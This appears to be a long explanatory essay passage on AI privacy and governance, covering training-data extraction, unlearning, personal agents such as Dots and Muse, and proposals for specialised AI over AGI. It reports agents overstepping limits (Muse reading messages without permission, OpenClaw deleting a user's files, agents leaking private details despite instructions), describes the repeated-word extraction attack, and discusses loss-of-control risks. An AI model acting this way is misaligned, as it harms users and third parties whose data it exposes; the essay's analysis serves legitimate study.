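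Tests can prove that a model leaks its training data, but they can't prove that it is safe. ChatGPT rarely reproduced its training data in normal use. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that prompting it to repeat a single word forever eventually made it output memorised text, some of which included real people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. OpenAI could block that prompt, but nobody can list all the undiscovered attacks, so it is hard to demonstrate that the chance of extracting personal data is "insignificant", as the EDPB's standard requires.

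Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any one example can change the model's weights and adds random noise to each change. The guarantee compares training with and without one particular example. For any possible result, the probability in one case is at most e^ε times the probability in the other, plus a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

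In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it had trained from scratch with differential privacy, with ε at most 2. At that setting, adding one training example can raise the chance of a given output from one in a million to at most about 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.4. Google detected no memorised passages in its tests. It also estimated that current private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier, which is a serious disadvantage for a company that competes on capability. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than to each person, so the model can still learn a rumour about someone if it appears on 500 websites.

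### Removing data afterwards

An objection is harder to honor after training, because no single part of the model's weights holds that person's data. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the data, which is far too expensive to do for each request. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* therefore calls the right to object largely theoretical once the data is in a trained model.

Researchers are working on unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It costs far less than retraining, but current methods often hide information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models after unlearning and found that they still retained, on average, 21% of the material meant to be removed. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers rounded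 the models' weights to fewer digits, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper computers. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely undid it.

Unlearning can also damage the rest of the model. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods in *MUSE*. Most could stop a model from reciting a text, but the methods made the model worse at other things and worked poorly when they had to handle one request after another. A company that receives objections every day would need a method that still works after thousands of requests.

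Developers can instead block certain outputs, and the Council's text would accept this for sensitive data that a company cannot delete. Blocking is quick but crude, since blocking a name affects everyone who has it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, which OpenAI blamed on a faulty tool. Blocking also offers no protection in an open-weight model, because users can remove the block.

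For now, objecting to the use of personal data is most effective before training starts. This favours rules like the one Meta followed in 2025, when it announced its training plans and gave users several weeks to opt out.

### Binding a model to its original purpose

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Mühlhoff and the lawyer Ruschemeier argue that people could remain exposed even if training data is fully anonymised. Once a developer has lawfully trained a model on anonymised data, the GDPR no longer applies, so the developer can sell the model or reuse it for almost anything that other laws allow.

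Suppose a hospital asks patients with depression to record their voices for research, and trains a model that detects depression from speech. The model contains no recordings and identifies no patient. An insurer could buy it, run it on calls from new customers, and charge those with depression more, even though the patients gave their recordings to help medicine. Better anonymisation wouldn't prevent this, because the people harmed were never in the dataset.

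Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would extend purpose limitation from data to models. Whoever trains a model would have to declare its purpose, and nobody could use it for anything else. The AI Act also relies on a declared purpose, but it lets a company give an existing model a new high-risk purpose if the company takes on a provider's duties. Under their proposal, the original purpose would still apply to anyone who later acquired the model.

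This rule would suit the hospital's model well but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose one. If the developer may declare "answering questions" as the purpose, the rule restricts almost nothing. If the developer must name a narrower purpose, it can hardly offer a general-purpose model, and the data limit becomes close to a development ban. Enforcement would also need some record of where each model came from, since an insurer's software does not show which patients' voices were used to train it.

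### Which risks a data limit reduces

Limits on training data directly reduce some harms to the people in the data. A model can't reproduce a phone number that was never in its data, and it is less likely to imitate a particular person's voice or writing. But a model may generate more false claims about someone when it has less real information about them. People also have an interest in deciding who profits from what they wrote, even if no data leaks.

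Such limits have much less effect on a model's general abilities. A model can learn to write malicious software from code, or learn chemistry from textbooks, without any personal data (filtering out dangerous knowledge is a separate technique). Developers can also replace some human writing with synthetic data generated by other models. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small programming model on filtered code and synthetic textbooks, and it outperformed much larger ones. Developers now also improve models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which requires no personal data.

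These methods usually start from a model already trained on much of the web, which is full of personal data. Requiring consent from every person mentioned would therefore slow general-purpose AI considerably, at least in the EU. Existing rules don't require this, and Article 88bis would move further away from requiring it. Apertus, a Swiss language model released in September 2025, suggests that more careful training is feasible. Its makers removed some personal data and excluded pages from websites that object to AI crawlers, even pages copied before the websites objected. Apertus performs well among fully open models but trails the best commercial ones, although its makers also had far less money and computing power.

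Even if a model's training data included nothing about a person, the model can still pose a serious privacy risk by inferring personal facts from what they write. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments by Reddit users and asked them to guess facts such as the writers' location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. It used small clues, such as a mention of a local traffic rule, in text that the researchers supplied after training.

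## Personal agents with access to private accounts

The Reddit comments in Staab and colleagues' experiment reached the models after training, so no limit on training data would have kept them out. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs. With each request, the surrounding software gives the model text to work from, called the context. The context may be one question or the user's last 200 emails. A company could train a model without any personal data and still sell an assistant that reads people's medical letters.

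A company can also read data without training on it. The French AI company Mistral says on its *Privacy* page that its assistant fetches data from connected accounts on demand, and that the company neither stores this data permanently nor trains on it. This keeps a user's emails out of the training data for future models but doesn't restrict which emails the assistant can open.

The difference matters most for personal agents, which use a model to carry out tasks over many steps in someone's own accounts.

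### OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later. Both are for adults only. Each agent has its own computer and browser in its company's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that Muse has more than 10 million users (Fortune, 2026). Some of them may have tried it only once. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for Dots. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. European data protection law therefore now matters a great deal for Dots.

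SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that Muse can connect to email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps, among others. Dots work across whatever apps the user connects. Since December they can also sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

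Both agents also act without being asked. In OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that an internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, or finds that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only after the user approves. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse makes unprompted suggestions based on details a person mentioned only once, but checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. A dot should also ask before making a payment or booking, and users must transfer money and change passwords themselves.

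Meta keeps each user's data on that user's cloud computer, but Sheasha (2026) acknowledges in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that "limited data" leaves the computer so that the models can run and the system's performance can be reported. Meta promises not to share conversations with its advertising systems. It may train on what people send to its models unless they opt out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI has a similar training setting, which covers both a dot's actions and data from connected apps.

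Deletion controls are weaker, at least for Dots. Muse users can tell the agent to "forget" specific things, but according to OpenAI's help pages, as Xcelcor quotes them, Dot users cannot view or delete individual memories.

### Booking a medical appointment

Suppose Nadia asks her agent to book a follow-up visit with her dermatologist after work next week. The agent needs very little information for this, but if it has full access to her mailbox and calendar, it can see far more.

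| Step | Least data needed | What full access exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the clinic | Its name and phone number | Every clinic, pharmacy and therapist that has written to her |
| Choose a time | Her free hours next week | The titles, places and guests of all her appointments |
| Identify the patient | Her name, date of birth and perhaps an insurance number | Payslips, tax letters and copies of her passport |
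| Give a reason | "Follow-up visit" | Test results, and friends' accounts of their own illnesses |
| Receive confirmation | One email address or phone number | All her other incoming mail until she disconnects the account |

If Nadia's mailbox holds 30,000 messages and two of them concern the clinic, full access exposes 15,000 times as many messages as the task needs. She may not remember the clinic's name, so something has to search the mailbox. An ordinary search program could do this and pass only those two messages to the model.

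Nadia could also send the agent the letter herself. In December, OpenAI began giving Dots their own email addresses, so users can forward a message without connecting their inboxes (Sharma, 2026, *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Dots their own email addresses*). OpenAI would still learn that she is seeing a dermatologist.

### Limits on reading, remembering and acting

The simplest way to limit an agent is to grant it access one account at a time. Nadia can connect her calendar but not her bank, and Muse lets people choose whether it can only read their email or also send it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page about apps connected to the chatbot, lists four levels. The strictest makes ChatGPT ask before it reads anything, and the loosest lets it take any supported action without further prompts. Permission for a whole account is still crude for a mailbox, which may hold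 records of someone's job, health, money and friendships. It also controls only access, so disconnecting a mailbox does not erase what the agent has already saved from it.

Muse's permissions can also be limited to a single task, transaction or period, according to Axios, so Nadia could share her calendar only until the clinic confirms. This shortens the exposure, but the agent could still open every entry during those few minutes unless the permission also specifies which dates it may see.

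Processing on the user's own device would keep the mailbox away from the company. An agent on Nadia's phone could find the clinic's letter and send out only the booking. But phones can run only fairly small models, which are worse at long tasks, and neither Dots nor Muse works this way. An agent installed at home may also send text to a model in the cloud, and it can still make mistakes. Axios reports that OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she gave it access to her email. As a compromise, Meta plans to offer a version of Muse later this year that runs in the cloud but encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so that Meta cannot read it.

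Separate memories would stop details from moving between parts of a person's life. If the agent kept health and work apart, it could not mention Nadia's skin condition while writing to her manager. OpenAI chose the opposite default. A dot and ChatGPT share memories, which saves users from repeating themselves. Users can turn the sharing off, but the dot keeps the memories it already has.

Requiring a user's confirmation before an agent sends a message or buys something restricts what the agent does, not what it reads. Darapaneni and colleagues also distinguish access control, which determines what data an agent can open, from action control, which applies when it acts. If Nadia reads the message to the clinic before approving it, she could delete an unnecessary sentence. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start doing so by reflex, so Muse asks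 only about the more sensitive steps.

All these settings work only if the product obeys them. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* describes a case where Muse apparently didn't, though one case can't show how common such failures are. Meta expects Muse to make mistakes, so a separate program called Sentinel checks everything the agent tries to send to the internet. Users can also look through a log of what the agent has done, and Dots have a similar view. Users' friends and employers can't see these records, even though the agent may have opened their messages.

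### Experiments on what agents disclose

To measure disclosure, researchers give a model a task and more private information than the task needs, then check what it passes on.

In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote 493 scenarios in which an agent has seen somebody's private information and must then, for example, write an email. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 revealed something it should not have in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%. The models did much better when the researchers instead asked them whether sharing the information would be acceptable. A company that tests its agent with a questionnaire about privacy could therefore badly underestimate how much the agent leaks.

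*CIMemories*, by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), tests something closer to a personal agent with a long memory. The researchers invented users with more than 100 personal details each and gave models various tasks, where a detail essential to one task might be inappropriate in another. For example, a diagnosis belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. The worst model inappropriately revealed up to 69% of the details. GPT-5 had revealed only 0.1% after one task but 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. An agent that works all day could get through 40 tasks quickly, so even a low rate per task could expose many details.

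Muse also negotiates for its users, which makes it harder to keep their information private. *MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 tasks in which several agents must reach agreement while each holds private information. GPT-5 leaked up to 35% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 51%, although the researchers had explicitly told them not to share it. The private information in these tasks is relevant to the negotiation, so an agent has more reason to use it than it would when booking a doctor's appointment.

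Better instructions help somewhat. In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that prompting reduced leaks when agents worked on realistic websites. But in *CIMemories*, models told to be careful tended to share either everything or nothing, and models with fewer leaks often did the task worse.

These experiments used fictional people and older models that companies have since replaced, so we can't infer from them how often Dots or Muse leak today. No comparable test of either product seems to be public. Newer models probably leak less, and both products add a check before the agent acts. It is less clear whether such a check would catch one needless sentence about Nadia's medication in an email she wanted to send.

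### Guidance from data protection authorities

The GDPR's data minimisation rule applies to a running agent as much as to training. The rule works well for a personal agent if the purpose is "book this appointment", but badly if the purpose is "help with everyday life", which could justify reading almost anything.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (2026) as a report on emerging risks, not as formal guidance. The ICO warned that companies might define their purposes for using personal data too broadly to allow open-ended tasks, and that agents might use more personal information than their instructions require or infer sensitive facts by accident. It also warned that personal assistants would concentrate a great deal of information in one place. The ICO holds that organisations stay responsible for what their agents do with personal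 data, however autonomously the agents work.

Other authorities have gone further. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published detailed guidance on agents, with particular emphasis on their memory. The same month, the Dutch authority warned people not to use OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on systems that hold sensitive data. None of these authorities appears to have made a formal decision on Dots or Muse.

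### What narrower access costs

Meta is open about the tradeoff between usefulness and privacy. Its Muse agent is "most useful when you connect it to your email", Sheasha writes. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that one user had it find and cancel forgotten subscriptions and another had it negotiate a cheaper internet bill. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by ABC News, would not trust Meta with that much access because of its record on user data.

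Limiting an agent's access reduces its usefulness more for some tasks than for others. Nadia loses almost nothing if her agent sees only her free hours and one letter, though she may have to spend a minute naming the clinic or forwarding a message. But to find a subscription she has forgotten, the agent has to look through months of payments, because she cannot point to it herself. Similarly, a dot cannot detect a higher internet bill unless it already has permission to read the bills. Granting access for one task only therefore works for requests that people make, but it rules out most of the unprompted help that OpenAI and Meta advertise.

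A compromise is to give the agent ongoing access to a limited set of data. Nadia could let it read messages from her internet provider but not the rest of her mailbox. She would still get bill alerts, but the agent could not help with anything she had not thought to set up in advance.

### Consent and other people's data

A user can agree to let an agent read her mailbox, but her friends wrote many of the messages in it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, points out that people who never use Meta's Muse agent may end up in its memory through their friends and family, with no way to opt out. In its announcement, Meta gives the example of Muse remembering guests' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner party invitations. The guests told their host about these restrictions, which may reveal an illness or a religion, but they did not tell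 Meta.

One defence of letting agents read correspondents' messages is that people already show letters to their partners and secretaries, and email companies' spam filters already process every message. Asking each correspondent for consent would make an agent, or even a spam filter, impossible to run. But a spam filter does not normally remember a correspondent's illness and bring it up months later during another task. Correspondents also can't rely on the account holder's privacy settings, because the account holder decides whether the company may train on their exchanges.

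The EU's GDPR exempts someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes, but not the company that supplies it. The user's consent does not cover their friends, so the company would need another legal basis for the friends' data, most likely legitimate interest. Legitimate interest would not be enough for details about a friend's health, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on payment services dealt with a similar problem. A budgeting app that reads a customer's bank account also sees the names of people who have sent the customer money, whom the board called "silent parties". It accepted that the app's maker could have a legitimate interest in processing their data to provide the service, but generally not in using the data for anything else. The same approach would let Nadia's agent read a friend's message to arrange a dinner but would not let the company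 train on it. A stricter version could also require the agent to delete what it learned about the friend after the dinner. Muse would then have to ask about allergies again before the next party, but this would not affect Nadia's medical booking.

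## Building specialised tools instead of general AI

An agent that could only book medical appointments would never need to read Nadia's payslips. It also couldn't cut her internet bill, write software or help plan a cyberattack. Several researchers want the AI industry to build many limited systems like this, and not to build one system that can do everything.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues in detail for building specialised tools instead of general AI. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technology. The essay proposes keeping most of the AI that existed in early 2025 but preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence until people know how to control them.

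### Aguirre's argument

1. AGI combines three properties. Autonomy means acting without much human oversight. Generality means handling many kinds of task, including new ones. Intelligence means competence at those tasks. In full AGI, all three match or exceed the best human experts.
2. The worst risks come from the combination. A superhuman chess program only plays chess, and a clever model that only answers questions leaves the decisions to people. A system with all three properties could replace people entirely, work too fast for anyone to supervise and design its own successors. Aguirre expects this to lead to superintelligence, which nobody could control.
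3. Systems that lack at least one of the properties, or have them only to a limited degree, can provide most of the benefits. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI when people can reliably control them.
4. Waiting is safer than rushing. People who postpone AGI can still build it later, but they may not be able to undo a loss of control.

The case for waiting is weaker for people who are already ill. Aguirre argues that almost everyone would still benefit from AGI if it came later, but someone who dies of cancer in the meantime would not. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

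Aguirre sorts some well-known systems by the three properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is general but neither autonomous nor as good as an expert. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is expert but narrow. MuZero, a program that learned chess, Go and video games without being told the rules, is general and expert.

AI agents have improved a great deal since the essay appeared in March 2025. Dots and Muse carry out long tasks across many apps, and the best models now match experts in many fields. By Aguirre's definitions, an agent built on one of those models is probably already strong in all three properties, even if it falls short of full AGI. A rule that seemed in 2025 to apply to future systems might therefore restrict products people use today.

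### Compute caps, licences and liability

Aguirre would prohibit any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, and any system that runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. In March 2025, no existing model had reached the training cap. The speed cap limits how fast an AI system can think. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, needed about 10^20 to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a person. The cap would let a system like o3 solve such puzzles at about human speed, but not 100 times faster.

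Better algorithms would weaken both caps. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need only about 10^25 in five years. Aguirre accepts that regulators might have to keep lowering the caps, which could eventually become useless.

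Below the caps, the rules get stricter with each property in which a system is strong.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
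| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a permanent off-switch and other controls |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are below an agreed level. Tier 3 requires a licence. Tier 4 is a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, because governments could lift the cap by international agreement.

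Legislation on this scale would take years, so Aguirre would start with liability. Suppose an agent empties a customer's bank account by mistake. Under ordinary American law, the customer usually has to show that a company was careless, but under strict liability it would be enough to show that the agent caused the loss. Liability would also be joint and several, so the customer could claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the company that built the agent, leaving the two to divide the cost. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, face criminal penalties.

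These rules would apply only to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it used less than about a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps. This would give companies a financial reason to sell tools instead of agents. But the threat of damages is a weak deterrent if a disaster is larger than the company can pay for, and Aguirre agrees that liability cannot replace regulation for risks of that size.

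### Scientist AI

Aguirre would accept a very general and very capable system if it were not autonomous. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, proposes a design for such a system with Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it.

It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The world model weighs each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. If two theories fit equally well but one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one gets about a thousandth (1/2^10) of the shorter one's weight.

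Scientist AI keeps all the plausible theories and averages their predictions. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether releasing a modified microbe would damage crops. If one theory puts the chance at 20% and an equally good one puts it at zero, Scientist AI would estimate 10%. A conventionally trained model might use only the second theory and predict no danger. A laboratory that tolerates a risk of only 1% would release the microbe based on the conventional model's prediction, but not based on Scientist AI's.

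Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals, and ways to act on the world. Their proposed Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no lasting goals, and its only action would be to output probabilities. The researchers suggest using it to help human scientists, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and to study how to build safer AI.

Nobody has built it at the scale of a leading model. The researchers acknowledge that the methods they use have worked only in particular domains, with theories short enough for fairly small neural networks to generate. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from donors. That is less than the cost of training one leading model from scratch. In 2026, LawZero and its partners published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested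 AI Predictor*, a formal argument that the right training objective would push such a system towards honest and cautious predictions, and that the constraints that make it accurate also discourage coordinated deception.

### Security, engineering and policing

Other researchers would give up generality instead. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) begins with an argument from computer security. A general model needs training data from all over the web, so it's hard for its developer to spot pages that an attacker has planted to corrupt the model. A model that accepts long and varied prompts also gives attackers more ways to bypass its safeguards.

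Engineers usually build complicated systems from small parts, or modules, each with a defined job. They can test each module separately and give it only the access it needs. A translation module needs the text, but not the internet, the user's files or a webcam. An attacker who takes it over can spoil translations but can't read the user's email. By contrast, if a language model automatically answers someone's email, an attacker may be able to use it to send spam to everyone in the address book.

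This is a good argument for restricting access, but that doesn't require a specialised model. An engineer could put a general model inside the translation module, without access to the internet or files, and gain much of the same protection. But the engineer could not define in advance everything the model might output.

Relins and Birks, policing researchers at the University of Leeds, consider that problem more serious in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026). Police can test a number-plate reader by running it on 10,000 photographs and counting its mistakes. That method doesn't work for a general model that summarises witness statements, because there is no single correct summary, and one that leaves out a crucial detail can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. An officer could catch the omission by rereading the statement, but would lose the time the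 summary was supposed to save.

Relins and Birks recommend that police use a narrow tool wherever one is viable, and record their reasons when it isn't. They would also pause the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks. Their recommendations appear in a preprint, and no police force has to follow them. They admit that a narrow tool will often be unavailable or too expensive. Narrow tools can also be misused. Face recognition software, one of the narrowest kinds of AI, led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams.

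The two papers would classify Shortlist differently. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many things, so Shortlist, a recruitment chatbot that refuses all other work, would count as specialised. Relins and Birks classify a system by its underlying model, so Shortlist would count as general however little it lets users do. Their definition is stricter, but without it a company could turn a general model into a "narrow tool" just by restricting what users can ask it to do.

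### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some developers have tried to make a general model ignorant of one dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Before training some of them, they filtered out documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. One program flagged documents with suspicious terms, and a trained classifier decided which flagged documents to drop. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

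The filtered models performed much worse than unfiltered models on biological threats, but equally well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. This was far less effective on the filtered models than on models that had been trained on the material and then trained to suppress it. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

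But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. A filtered model with a search engine might therefore find much of what its developer had left out of the training data. The developer would also have to restrict what the model can read.

Filtering can be more precise than deleting whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and passages about it from the training data. In their largest models, this reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of about 7,000, and it affected related subjects such as biology much less. Filtering worked better as the models grew, but even the largest were tiny by commercial standards, and a far more capable model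 might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. In August 2025, the company reported that filtering had removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even without filtering, the model had limited knowledge, so the test doesn't show how well filtering would work on a leading model.

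These experiments suggest that developers can remove a body of facts from a model, but it's harder to see how they could remove a skill that has both good and bad uses. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a web browser can also find one for an attacker, so a developer who filtered out that skill would lose the defensive use too. Filtering makes a general model safer in one respect, but it doesn't make the model specialised, because a model that knows nothing about anthrax may still be able to write software, negotiate contracts and run a company.

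### Specialised and general models compared

Specialised systems do best when the task has a clear measure of success and plenty of suitable data. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about 100,000 times less compute than GPT-4 but was far better at predicting protein structures. The system that greatly reduced radiologists' workload in the Swedish breast screening trial was also specialised.

General models have often caught up with specialised ones in tasks that depend on language and reasoning. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, given carefully designed prompts, made 27% fewer errors on medical exam questions than the best model with extra medical training. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical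 Olympiad, but took up to three days over some problems. A year later, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

A recent result in physics is similar. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a model that the start-up trained specially on physicists' research tasks. The model scored 7.1 on the FrontierPhysics test, while Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33.3. The comparison is uneven because BenchFlow started from a small, cheap model. But a laboratory choosing between the two would care about the score and the price, and would probably choose the general model for hard problems.

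El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a statistical reason why generality helps. Stein's paradox shows that when estimating three or more quantities from noisy data, using all the data together can reduce the total expected error, even if the quantities are unrelated. The researchers respond that this argument leaves out the cost of computing and depends on all the data being safe to learn from. Both objections are fair, but developers who can afford the computing have mostly chosen generality.

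### A new drug and new proofs

Comparing two of AI's recent successes helps show what a policy of specialised tools would give up. One is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used specialised software to choose a protein to target and then design a molecule that blocks it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug with 71 patients. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. In September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient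 in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval.

General models produced the year's major results in mathematics. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) discusses a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable, which showed that a famous conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had a computer-checkable version of the proof by the next day.

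The difference in speed has a lot to do with how results are checked. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics, a computer can often test a proposed solution almost instantly and at very little cost. An AI system can therefore try a huge number of ideas and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Rentosertib's lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well, and a better model could not shorten the time patients' lungs take to respond.

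That supports Aguirre's claim that medicine would lose fairly little, at least in the short run. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of the essay's chapter on tools, argues that biologists and chemists with powerful tools could do much of the work without AGI. But general AI could still help by proposing drugs that are less likely to fail in trials. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. The magazine also reports doubts about presenting AI as the discoverer, because new knowledge usually comes from people working together with a growing set of tools.

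The loss in mathematics depends on how strict the policy is. If developers could build only narrow systems, they would have to give up the models behind these proofs and hope that successors to AlphaProof could catch up. Aguirre's plan is more permissive. A model that proves theorems when asked and does nothing else would be general and expert but passive, which puts it in tier 2. Its developer could train it after registering it, as long as it stayed below the compute caps. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models would have stayed below those caps, because the company does not publish its compute figures.

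### Why companies turn tools into agents

A passive model would have to stay passive, but Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes a well-known argument that it won't. A tool gives advice and waits for a person to act on it, which is slower and more expensive than letting an agent act at once. Agents can also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which experiments to run and which information to look for. A company that sells only tools will therefore lose customers to one that sells agents.

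For example, a tool could tell Nadia that another internet company is $20 a month cheaper, but she might never call it. An agent could negotiate a discount while she was at work. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that rivalry between companies and between countries favours increasingly autonomous AI. OpenAI and Meta have since started selling general agents to the public, which supports their argument.

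Turning such a tool into an agent can also be very easy. A person or a short program could ask Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say preventing it will take security measures and laws as well as good design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise limits its guarantees to the predictor itself and does not rule out the predictor's use as part of an agent.

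Aguirre concedes that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive, and offers two kinds of reply. The first is technical. Developers could train models that plan only a short way ahead, or "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do. They could also combine many modules in a way that people can follow. The compute caps would make this modular approach more attractive because they would rule out the largest single models.

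The other reply is that agents are worth more partly because their makers don't pay for all the risks. Suppose an agent would earn a company $50 more per customer each year than a tool would. If strict liability added an expected $80 per customer in damages and insurance, the company would make more by selling the tool. Strict liability could work well for everyday harms, which insurers can price, but it would work less well for a rare catastrophe or for a developer in a country without such a law.

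Aguirre also anticipates the problem in his definitions. A system counts as autonomous if somebody could easily make it so, and a developer that wants the exemption for passive systems must show that its model would stay passive even after modest changes. These rules close the loophole, but very few general, expert models might then qualify as passive. Programmers were already turning GPT-4 into a clumsy agent in 2023 by feeding its answers back to it as new instructions, and the same trick works much better with a more capable model. If the theorem-proving model didn't qualify, it would move up to tier 3, where its developer would need approval before training it.

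### Restricting what AI controls and knows

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that policies like Aguirre's compute caps limit the wrong thing. Luuk thinks even a superintelligent system can do little without relevant knowledge and the power to act. Archimedes, for example, was a genius, but he could not have discovered relativity without the mathematics and experiments of the next 2,000 years.

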